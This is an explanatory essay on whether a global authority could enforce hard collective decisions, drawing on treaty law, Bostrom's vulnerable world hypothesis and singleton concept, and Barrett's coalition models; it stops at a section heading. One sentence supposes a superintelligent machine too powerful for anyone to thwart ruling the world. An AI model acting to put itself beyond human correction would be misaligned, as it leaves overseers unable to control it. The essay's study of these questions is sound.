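# Could a global authority be given the power to enforce hard collective decisions?

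## What would it mean to give a global authority enforcement power?

A global authority is a body whose decisions on some matter bind every state, including states that object. Enforcement power is the ability to detect breaches of a decision and to stop or punish them, whether or not the offender consents. People have argued for centuries about whether any body should have both the authority and the power to enforce it. The question is more pressing now because humanity may be able to avert some dangers to its survival only if nearly every state, and sometimes nearly every person, accepts a burdensome restriction. Some writers conclude that the power to impose such restrictions on the unwilling matters more than most other things people could work on. Others think an authority with that power would itself be a grave danger.

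Suppose a type of laboratory experiment could, if it went wrong, release a disease that no country could contain. The governments of 190 states agree to stop these experiments, but one other government refuses, perhaps because it thinks the risk is exaggerated or hopes to develop medicines its rivals won't have. Its laboratories are in its own territory, and it has signed no agreement to stop.

The refusing state's current legal position is fairly strong. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1980), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so the 190 can bind only themselves. A treaty rule can also become customary international law and bind outsiders, but this seems to be of little use against a state that has objected from the start. Article 2(7) of the Charter of the United Nations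 (1945) bars the United Nations from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except to apply enforcement measures under Chapter VII. That chapter, reproduced in Bruxelles2's *The Charter of the United Nations*, lets the Security Council determine that a threat to the peace exists and decide how to respond. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the decision, so enforcement will be blocked if the refusing state is one of the five or has an ally among them.

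The commentary *Article 34* traces the consent rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. Sovereignty is a state's recognised right to govern its territory without outside interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* defines its core as supreme authority within a territory, where authority means a right to command and not merely the power to do so. In the laboratory case, a strong neighbour might be able to bomb the laboratories without having any right to, while a world court might have the right to close them but no means of doing it. A state can also be sovereign over some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union govern their own defence but share control of their currencies and trade policies with EU authorities. A state could in principle hand over control of laboratory safety and keep its authority over everything else.

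A government might refuse even though the disease would reach its own people too, partly because of the collective action problem, in which each party does better by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, applies this to climate change, terrorism and humanitarian intervention. Everyone gains from a solution but only those who do the work bear the burden, so each state waits for another to act. The essay proposes an authority that organises the common effort and shares the burden fairly. That would help with free riders, who want the danger gone but would like others to do the work, though it would do less about a government that does not believe in the danger.

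How much one refusal matters depends on the danger. If 190 of 191 states cut their pollution, the world still gets most of the benefit. One refusal matters much more where a single accident could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that kills off humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Fewer laboratories still mean fewer chances of an accident, but a single programme that continues could cause the catastrophe despite everyone else's restraint. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises this worry in his vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some future technology would by default devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance grew much stronger. A tyranny that nobody could ever remove might also be an existential catastrophe, because it might destroy most of humanity's potential even if billions of people survived. An authority set up to prevent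 existential catastrophes could conceivably become such a tyranny.

### Five steps of enforcement

Enforcing the ban on the unwilling state would take five steps, and one body need not be able to do them all.

Someone has to decide on the ban by a rule that binds even those who voted against it. Parliaments routinely make decisions this way, but a treaty would not bind the refusing government.

Someone then has to detect breaches. This is easy when a state openly refuses the ban, but harder when a government signs it and carries on in secret. The suspicion that some have done so gives honest governments a reason to restart their own work, so inspectors also have to reassure them that others are complying.

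Enforcement also requires someone to rule on disputed cases, such as a government's claim that its experiment is vaccine research that the ban permits. Kant complained in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that without a common tribunal each state is judge in its own case, and that victory in war ends a dispute without establishing who was right. In the early fourteenth century, Dante had argued for a universal monarch partly because he thought a quarrel between two equal rulers required a third party with jurisdiction over both.

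Punishment works by making a member worse off for breaking an agreement than for keeping it, and this does not require a central army. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's 1713 plan for a permanent congress of European princes. If a member defied the congress, all the others were to arm, attack it together and share the expense. The plan's weakness is that every prince would prefer to leave the burden of fighting to the others' soldiers, so punishing a member creates another collective action problem.

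Physical prevention takes away the ability to break the rules, for instance by seizing the laboratory's equipment. It matters most where punishment would come too late, or where the offender does not fear it. In 1946, for example, Einstein proposed a world government with sole control of offensive weapons, so that no state would have the means to start a major war.

Existing institutions have some of these powers without the others. The Security Council can decide, judge and order punishment, but it relies on others to carry the order out, which is why the United Nations Charter obliges members to assist in any action the organisation takes and to give no help to its target. The European Union makes binding common decisions on trade and much else, but it has almost no power over its members' decisions about war. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* gives Britain's part in the Iraq war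 as an example. A great power acting alone can punish and sometimes prevent, but the rest of the world does not accept that it has the right to decide. The same essay argues that the American war in Iraq emboldened other states and groups to defy the United States.

### From a secretariat to a world state

A treaty secretariat, an office that collects members' reports and convenes their meetings but cannot give them orders, is at the weak end of the range of possible bodies. What the political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter calls global governance is near that end too. It consists of networks of officials, regulators and judges who work with their counterparts abroad to solve common problems without coercion. A single-purpose agency would be significantly stronger. In the laboratory case, it might have inspectors with a right of entry and the power to impose sanctions, but only on that one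 subject. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Pogge has proposed something like this on a larger scale, in which central organs with their own means of coercion would have the final say in some areas and states would keep it in others.

The strongest form of global authority would be a world government with a state's general powers of law, taxation and superior force. The legal scholar Richard Falk, who opposes the idea, says it would require at least compulsory third-party settlement of all disputes, complete disarmament of states and regions, and a global legislature backed by enforcement and under some form of central leadership.

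An authority can govern many subjects with little force, as the European Union does, or few subjects with a great deal of force. Einstein's proposed world government would have been the second kind. Its main task was to settle conflicts between nations, and it would have held every offensive weapon for that purpose. The world state that the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt described in 2003 could also be of this kind. It would hold a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but it could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone. Wendt thinks it would not need a single army or a single leader, provided that it could make binding choices about the use of force and enforce a collective response to threats. Objections to a world government that controls everything therefore do not apply to these narrower versions.

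*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers would include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart could each be a singleton. An agency that oversees laboratories would not be one, however strict its inspectors, and neither would a world government if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

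A moral code is the form least like a government. Bostrom imagines a single code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents accept it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, it is in everyone else's interest to join. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world, Bostrom counts it as a singleton, even without a capital city or police. In terms of the five steps, everybody would do a little of the detecting, judging and punishing, and the punishment would consist largely of withheld favours. It is less clear how followers would physically prevent a violation. A state that could live without the goodwill of the other 190 might carry on with its experiments. Compliance would then not be enforced well enough for the code to count as a singleton.

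Bostrom calls all these forms singletons because each could solve global coordination problems. An argument for a singleton is therefore not necessarily an argument for a world government. Someone could accept that the world needs a way to stop the laboratory and still hope that a looser arrangement would be enough.

### The older debate

The classic argument that agreements need force behind them is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). When two parties promise to perform later and no power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion voids the promise, and whoever performs first exposes himself to the other. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", Hobbes wrote. He did not argue for a similar power over states. Kings, he wrote, stand armed like gladiators, but in doing so they protect their subjects' industry, and the misery of lawless individuals does not follow. Kant thought that reason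 pointed towards a state of all nations, but that states would reject it in practice. He settled for a league of free states that would keep the peace without compelling its members, partly because he expected a universal monarchy to end in despotism. He admitted that under such a league war would always threaten to break out again.

Nuclear weapons revived the bolder idea of a world state. After 1945 Einstein, the university president Robert Hutchins and the columnist Dorothy Thompson called for one immediately, and as late as 1950 a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions in favour of world federalism. By then the cause was already failing. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the turn to late 1946, when the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons collapsed, and the Cold War completed the decline. Scholars returned to the subject in the 2000s. Wendt argued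 that a world state was inevitable, and Daniel Deudney argued for a small, decentralised world republic to prevent nuclear war. Deudney has since called the top-down world state conceptually dead, and now argues for a federal order in which states restrain one another.

### Needed, attainable, safe

This history raises three questions, and a good argument about one is easily mistaken for an answer to another. Does the world need an authority with enforcement power, or could looser arrangements avert the same dangers? Could states ever create such an authority? Would it be safe, considering both what it might do and the harm done in setting it up? An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* sorts critics' objections similarly, into claims that world government is infeasible, undesirable or unnecessary. Rousseau's objection combines the first two. He thought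 that only a revolution could establish a European federation, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

Around 1960 two American realists, Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, but neither knew how to get the United States and the Soviet Union to accept one. Their position is bleak but coherent, because something can be necessary without being achievable. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports that Bertrand Russell once argued that total disarmament was not going to happen, that global government was therefore immediately necessary, and that the only way to achieve it was to wage war on the Soviet Union. He treated the need for a global government as if it also settled whether one was achievable and whether it was worth a war.

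The answers also depend on one another. James Burnham, another American writer of the period, held that a world state could arise only through imperial conquest. Niebuhr feared that a world government founded before people had enough in common would need authoritarian methods to rule at all. If either was right, the authority the world could get may differ from the one its defenders have in mind.

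## Why might enforcement matter more than most other priorities?

The argument for putting enforcement first is mainly about whether the world needs it. The version below draws on several writers, none of whom defends the whole argument.

1. The gravest dangers to humanity come from human action and not from nature.
2. Remedies for these dangers work only if nearly every state complies, and sometimes nearly every person.
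3. Where the stakes are high, some states will not comply voluntarily.
4. A power to enforce would help against many dangers, including some that nobody has foreseen.
5. Building that power is therefore more important than most work on single dangers.

Humanity has lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but with nuclear weapons for only about eighty, so its long survival is better evidence about natural dangers than about those it creates. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom thinks it plausible that technology poses the greater risk, though he is less sure about disasters short of existential catastrophe. The case for enforcement may not depend much on whether technology is the greater risk, because states can also need to act together against a natural danger such as an asteroid.

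### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

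Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had realised that anyone could set one off with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He would want to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the US government closed its physics departments, the dismissed researchers would wonder why until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. If it banned glass, pieces would still be lying around for years. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, people flee the others, and the authorities keep order with informants, constant monitoring and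 perhaps execution on the spot.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And people and states have such varied motives that a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

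By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than twice the share of humanity that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed. He deliberately set the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who values living in a sovereign state, for example, might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. The hypothesis could therefore be true without humanity's survival being in question.

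### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it. The more damage each attack does, the less easy attacks have to be to threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend the year making a disease that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

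In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack, so neither could expect to strike first and escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through relatively unharmed. Each side would then have had a reason to attack for fear that the other was about to. Races can create similar incentives. In a race to build machine superintelligence, the leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks.

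Type-2b vulnerabilities involve many actors, each of whom does a little harm. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is, and the world heats by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or factory owner could devastate civilisation, but all of them would have the usual reasons to keep emitting.

The last type, Type-0, is an accident that better coordination would not have prevented. A technology carries a hidden risk, and the people in charge go ahead because they believe the benefits are worth it. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and eventually consumes the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb test to release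 about 6 megatons. The bomb released 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. An enforcement power would be little help here, because the authority would probably have approved the experiment too.

### Two gaps in governance

Bostrom considers four ways of making a vulnerable world safe. One is to give up technological development, but he thinks that stopping it altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A second way is to change people's motives, which might help if only a few governments were dangerous but would do little about Type-1 vulnerabilities. It might take one attacker, a hundred or ten thousand to cause devastation with a new technology, and nobody knows the number in advance. If these possibilities are about equally likely, halving the number of would-be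 attackers will seldom leave fewer than the number required, and Bostrom guesses that it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

The remaining two ways correspond to what he calls governance gaps. One gap is in preventive policing, a state's ability to stop, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act. At the extreme, such policing might involve a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones. The other gap is in global governance, the ability to solve the gravest problems between states even when some have strong incentives to break an agreement or never sign it.

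Global governance is needed to stop states from launching a first strike when they could do so safely, while policing is the main way to stop individuals from using easily made nuclear weapons. A disease that could kill billions after one release would require both, because a state might refuse to monitor its citizens closely enough, perhaps citing constitutional protections of privacy. Bostrom thinks other states would have grounds for complaint even if that state were otherwise admirably governed.

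He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He presents it as one consideration in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. The hypothesis supports only the power to deal with the highest-stakes problems, not general powers over trade or culture. In theory, a single superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

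### Hanson's and Nielsen's criticisms

The economist Robin Hanson raised several objections to an early version of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom says little about the disadvantages of stronger governance because people already know them well. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance in the far future should look equally hard for new harms. Bostrom can answer that he never claimed to have weighed both sides, but someone who concludes that enforcement should be a top priority can't say the same.

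Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, as many people in technology circles had warned. He quotes Anders Sandberg, a researcher who compared the theoretical lethality of weapons through history and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. An AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

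This is good evidence against the idea that easy mass destruction is steadily approaching, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a black ball might arrive without any trend. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was chief of staff of the US armed forces, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry they could easily start one, and it might burn across the whole surface. He has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable for reasons its inhabitants could not have suspected.

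But this reply also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Nielsen accepts that nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. He thinks people can still judge how plausible it is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. That seems right, but such judgements leave a lot of room for disagreement, and Nielsen suspects that people's professional backgrounds strongly influence what they believe. He sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", according to which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. There are many positions between the two hypotheses.

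Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with firefighters and fire-resistant materials, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. Better defences might therefore reduce the need for enforcement. Bostrom agrees that protective technology should come first where possible, but points out that good defences against some weapons may be much harder to develop, or may never exist. Nielsen remains very reluctant to accept mass surveillance as the remedy. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not say which he finds most promising.

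Hanson's broadest worry is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit an extreme case, and policy built around unlikely catastrophes might go wrong in the same way. For every extreme scenario that favours more governance there may be one that favours less, and they are very hard to weigh against each other. He thinks existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology as an example. He proposes making governance better at providing its benefits without its drawbacks.

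### How much does one refusal matter?

The premise that nearly every state must comply is true of some dangers and false of others. Suppose ten states each run a programme with an independent 1 per cent chance per decade of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If nine states adopt a safeguard that works perfectly, the chance falls to 1 per cent, so nine-tenths of the states have removed about nine-tenths of the risk. Over a century, the chance would be about 63 per cent with no safeguards and 9.6 per cent with one state holding out. The safeguard therefore does a great deal of good without the last state, though persuading that state would still be well worthwhile.

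The last state may be more dangerous than the calculation implies. It might have refused because it is careless, and it might attract the work that others have banned. *What if states don't listen?* (2022), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines researchers moving to a state where they know nobody will prosecute them. If five of the nine banned programmes moved and carried on as before, the risk per decade would be nearly 6 per cent.

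A race towards one dangerous technology works differently. Suppose the technology would destroy everyone regardless of who built it. If nine states stop, the tenth may still build it in twenty years instead of ten. That delay is valuable because it gives people time to develop defences or change the tenth government's mind, and a weak state might never finish without other countries' discoveries to copy. But if the tenth state can finish alone, only complete compliance prevents the disaster.

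Malicious individuals can produce the same all-or-nothing result. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction whatever the penalty. At one in a million, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world and ten in a country of 10 million. If nuclear bombs were easy to make and only that country failed to police them, the world might lose ten cities, which would be terrible but would not devastate civilisation. If the weapon were instead a disease that could kill billions after one release, any one of those ten people could devastate civilisation.

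States can need a common decision even when they want the same thing and none of them is selfish or malicious. When several actors judge the same evidence separately, the one that most underestimates the danger is the one that goes ahead, a problem Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten governments each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a disastrous experiment, and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would approve it is about 65 per cent. If a majority vote bound them all, six would have to make the same mistake, which would happen about once in 7,000 times. Real governments read the same studies and copy each other's reasoning, so the benefit of a binding vote would be much smaller.

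Asteroid defence requires states to contribute something, rather than refrain from something. Pavel Dufek (2019), in *Why a World State Is Unavoidable in Planetary Defense*, points out that it invites free riding, because it protects everyone whether or not they pay. He concludes that it needs a central authority with the power to coerce. One objection is that 150 of the world's 200 or so states might be able to pay for it without the rest. Dufek replies that states will treat a rule as binding only if they expect enough others to follow it. Once some see that others can get away with not paying, the arrangement may collapse.

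This reply is plausible where the burden is heavy and many contributors are necessary. It is less convincing if one rich state would gladly pay for the whole system to save itself, since the others' free riding would do no harm. Dufek has a better argument for that case. The system might rely on nuclear weapons and powerful lasers, and he thinks states would cooperate willingly only if an impartial authority above them all controlled these weapons. He claims that the world will need something like a world state if it wants this kind of defence. Like Bostrom, he doesn't recommend creating one, and he takes no position on whether it would be good.

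### Why governments refuse

*What if states don't listen?* sorts the reasons a government might not comply into four types. The government may not know about a danger or how to reduce it, it may lack the money or expertise, it may think the remedy too costly or unpopular, or it may simply not want to comply. The effective altruism movement responds to the first three with research, practical help and lobbying, respectively. The essay's table has only a question mark as the response to the fourth.

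The essay gives several examples of refusal. Between 2005 and 2007 Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, more than any other country, and 81 per cent of the patients died. Its government stopped scientists from sharing virus samples with foreign laboratories. In 1965 Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said that if India built a nuclear bomb his people would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their own. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments rejected the World Health Organization's guidance but could still count on its help, because the organisation wanted to eliminate the virus everywhere.

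These examples show that voluntary arrangements often fail, but it is less clear that they belong in the fourth category. Bhutto's stated reason was India's bomb, and a guarantee against it might have changed his decision. Perhaps very few governments refuse "full stop", and apparent refusals are usually demands that nobody has been willing to meet. If so, better offers and guarantees would be alternatives to enforcement, which would still be necessary where no acceptable offer exists or there is no time to find one.

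Bostrom's more general example is the Cold War. Both superpowers knew throughout that nuclear weapons might annihilate them, and getting rid of most of those weapons could have reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet after decades of effort they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom thinks it would be unwise to stake civilisation on the hope that a greater risk would make states cooperate, partly because a more dangerous technology could also create stronger incentives to cheat.

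Critics of the essay's approach doubt that great powers would submit to enforcement. The essay replies that the United States has lost nearly half of its cases at the World Trade Organization and China a third, and that both have respected the rulings because they broadly accept free trade. This arrangement seems closer to a self-enforcing agreement, which each member has its own reasons to keep, than to power over an unwilling state. The essay also argues that enforcement against weak states alone would be better than none, but much of the risk would remain if the great powers ran the largest and most dangerous programmes.

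### One power for many dangers

Enforcement looks most attractive as a general capacity, set up before anyone knows which danger will require it. Bostrom stresses that states are slow to agree, because they have to argue about whether a measure is necessary, negotiate the details and set up the means to carry it out. By the time one reluctant government agrees, another may have changed its mind. Yet a new danger could strike within days or hours of the first warning, for instance if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published biology result into a weapon. A body that already had inspectors, a decision procedure and some means of compulsion could respond much faster than states that still had to negotiate.

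The same power might also prevent slower losses that involve no catastrophe. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, and farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. Competition between space colonists might one day similarly favour those who care only about making more copies of themselves.

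Assadi identifies three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead somewhere undesirable. States could coordinate strongly without a world government. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could safely ignore their competitors. If the world needs at least one of these to choose its future, the chance that it fails to choose is at least the chance that it gets none of them. For illustration, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of no world government, a 60 per cent chance that strong coordination is then missing too, and a 70 per cent chance that, without either, defence does not help. Multiplying these gives at least a 29 per cent chance that the world fails to choose its future, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of its affairs. Assadi does not claim that an unchosen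 future would necessarily be bad.

Enforcement is therefore useful against an unusually wide range of dangers, but different dangers need different kinds of it. Inspectors who can find a hidden missile factory may be no use against one person making a biological weapon. Stronger policing within states could even make wars between them worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. For slower dangers, there may also be alternatives to enforcement. Assadi cites the campaign to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a case where states coordinated successfully with no government above them.

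### From importance to priority

Even if all four premises are true, people should not necessarily work on enforcement before other things, because effort might not bring it any closer. Assadi measures a problem's tractability as the difference between the risk if nobody makes an effort and the risk if people make the best effort they reasonably can, so even a huge problem can score close to zero. His own subject may be one of these, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, deciding to resist competition may not achieve much.

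Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the ranking. Suppose the lack of a global authority creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, and an authority would remove all of it. A campaign that raises the chance of getting the authority by 0.1 percentage points then lowers the risk by 0.01 points. Suppose also that a programme to screen laboratory staff has a one in ten chance of halving a separate 1 per cent risk. It lowers the risk by 0.05 points, five times as much, although it addresses a much smaller danger. The campaign would lower the risk more only if it raised the chance of an authority by more than half a percentage point, and this ignores any harm the authority might do.

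Bostrom suggests that anyone who wants to reduce these dangers might sensibly begin with partial measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and stricter checks on biotechnology customers. He adds that these measures cover only some of the possible dangers and that the protection might be temporary, so anyone with a chance to influence global governance should take that chance seriously.

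*What if states don't listen?* defends a more modest priority. It calls for research into when sovereignty prevents grave risks from being reduced and what could lawfully be done about it, along with proposals such as a United Nations unit that could send investigators anywhere in the world. Research is cheap compared with building an authority, and some of it could be useful even if the authority is never built. It might also show whether the problem is as hopeless as it looks. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the problem is intractable, but it supports a research programme, not the claim that enforcement matters more than most other priorities.

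The value of enforcement also depends on the decision it enforces. In the laboratory case, the one government that refuses the ban hopes its experiments will lead to new medicines. If the other 190 are right about the danger, forcing it to stop might save the world. If they are wrong and a natural pandemic comes, enforcement will have closed the only laboratories still working on medicines that could have cured it.

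## How far can states cooperate without a central enforcer?

Much of the case for an enforcing authority would disappear if states could hold one another to their agreements, and sometimes they can. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) tried to work out how large and how demanding such agreements can be. He started from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. A state can take a treaty-breaker to the International Court of Justice, but it cannot force the offender to defend itself there or accept the punishment, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization points out in an account of Barrett's model.

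### Ten states and a common danger

A simplified version of the model has ten identical states, each of which can either contribute to reducing a common danger or do nothing. A contribution takes 3.5 units from the state that makes it and gives every state, including that one, a benefit of 1 unit. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 units to get 1 back, so it does nothing. If all ten contribute, each gives up 3.5 units and receives 10, for a gain of 6.5.

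Some of the states could form a coalition that does whatever is best for its members as a group, with any state free to join or leave. If the coalition has three members, each contribution costs 3.5 but brings the members only 3 in total, so none of them contribute. If it has four, each contribution brings them 4, so they all contribute. Each member then gains 0.5, while each of the six outsiders gains 4 without contributing.

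None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then stop contributing and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. No outsider wants to join either, because a fifth member would receive 5 and contribute 3.5, for a net gain of 1.5, less than the 4 it gets by staying out. Larger coalitions are unstable. If one of five members leaves, the other four still find it worthwhile to contribute, so the leaver's net gain rises from 1.5 to 4.

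| Members | Each member gains | A member would gain by leaving | Each outsider gains | An outsider would gain by joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

Four is therefore the only stable coalition size at which any state contributes, and the ten states together gain 26 out of a possible 65. With 190 states and the other numbers unchanged, the coalition would still have four members but would achieve only about 2 per cent of the possible gain.

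In Barrett's own versions, states choose how much to contribute. The FAO gives an example with ten countries in which each further unit of pollution control costs more than the last. The stable coalition has three members, who earn 4,600 each while outsiders earn 6,200. A fourth member would earn 5,600, so nobody else joins. The agreement raises the world's total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable coalition can include anything from no countries to all of them. But when many countries share the problem, large coalitions form only if full cooperation would add very little to what countries would do anyway. Members can punish a country for leaving only by cutting back their own contributions, and they have little reason to do so in a large group because one departure barely affects them.

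These results depend on each contribution doing some good by itself. Eradicating a disease is different, because the disease could spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it. If success requires all ten states and is worth 10 to each of them, a state that drops out sees its net gain fall from 6.5 to zero. The agreement then needs no enforcer, as long as every state wants the disease gone and trusts the others to do their part. So an all-or-nothing danger may be easier to deal with than a gradual one when governments agree about it. It is much harder to deal with when one government, like the one that refuses the laboratory ban, thinks the danger is exaggerated.

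### What a penalty would have to do

An enforcer could make all ten states contribute. When the other nine contribute, a state gets 9 instead of 6.5 by defecting, a gain of 2.5. To deter defection, the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it must be more than 2.5. If the enforcer detects half of all breaches, the fine must be more than 5. If it detects only one in ten, the fine must be more than 25, which is far more than a state gets from the whole arrangement, and some states might fight rather than pay. An enforcer with good inspectors can therefore deter defection with milder punishments.

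A later penalty is no use if a single breach kills everyone, because nobody is left to impose or pay it. The threat of a fine might still deter a government that wrongly believes a dangerous experiment is safe, since it expects to be around to pay. But the threat would have to work every time. An enforcer that fails to deter an illegal fishing fleet can raise the fine next year, but it could not learn from a breach that killed everyone. The enforcer would therefore have to punish earlier steps, such as buying the equipment, or physically prevent the experiment.

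Without a central enforcer, states must punish violators themselves, which harms the punishing states too. They have found several ways to deal with this problem, but each works only for some dangers.

### Repeated dealings

States deal with each other year after year, so each can withhold future cooperation from those that defect. Suppose the ten states play the game every year and agree that if anyone defects, all of them will stop contributing for good. A defector would gain 2.5 in the first year and lose 6.5 in every later one. No state would defect as long as each valued next year's gains at least 28 per cent as much as this year's. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, known as folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain full cooperation without an enforcer.

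Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thinks these theorems are a poor guide to treaties because they assume that the parties cannot renegotiate. After one state defects, the other nine could still gain 5.5 a year each by cooperating without it, but they would gain nothing if they carried out their threat. They would be strongly tempted not to punish the defector, and it could expect this from the start. With three or more states, it may be impossible to design a self-enforcing treaty that sustains full cooperation. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would be most valuable, because the temptation to free ride is then greatest and only stiff penalties would deter it.

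Reciprocity works better when a few states deal with each other often and can punish only the offender. Trade is the best example. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and a World Trade Organization panel ruled that they broke its rules. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, to begin less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) uses the case to show how a credible threat can work without being carried out. The case also suggests that great powers respect trade rulings out of fear of retaliation as well as belief in free trade.

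Reciprocity suits dangers where breaches are visible and survivable and the injured state can respond in kind, as with fishing quotas or perhaps arms limits between two rivals. The EU could retaliate against the United States by blocking imports of Florida's oranges, but no state can exclude a single country from the benefits of a stable climate. Reciprocity would also be little use against a laboratory's dangerous experiment, since responding with another would only increase the risk.

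### Trade penalties

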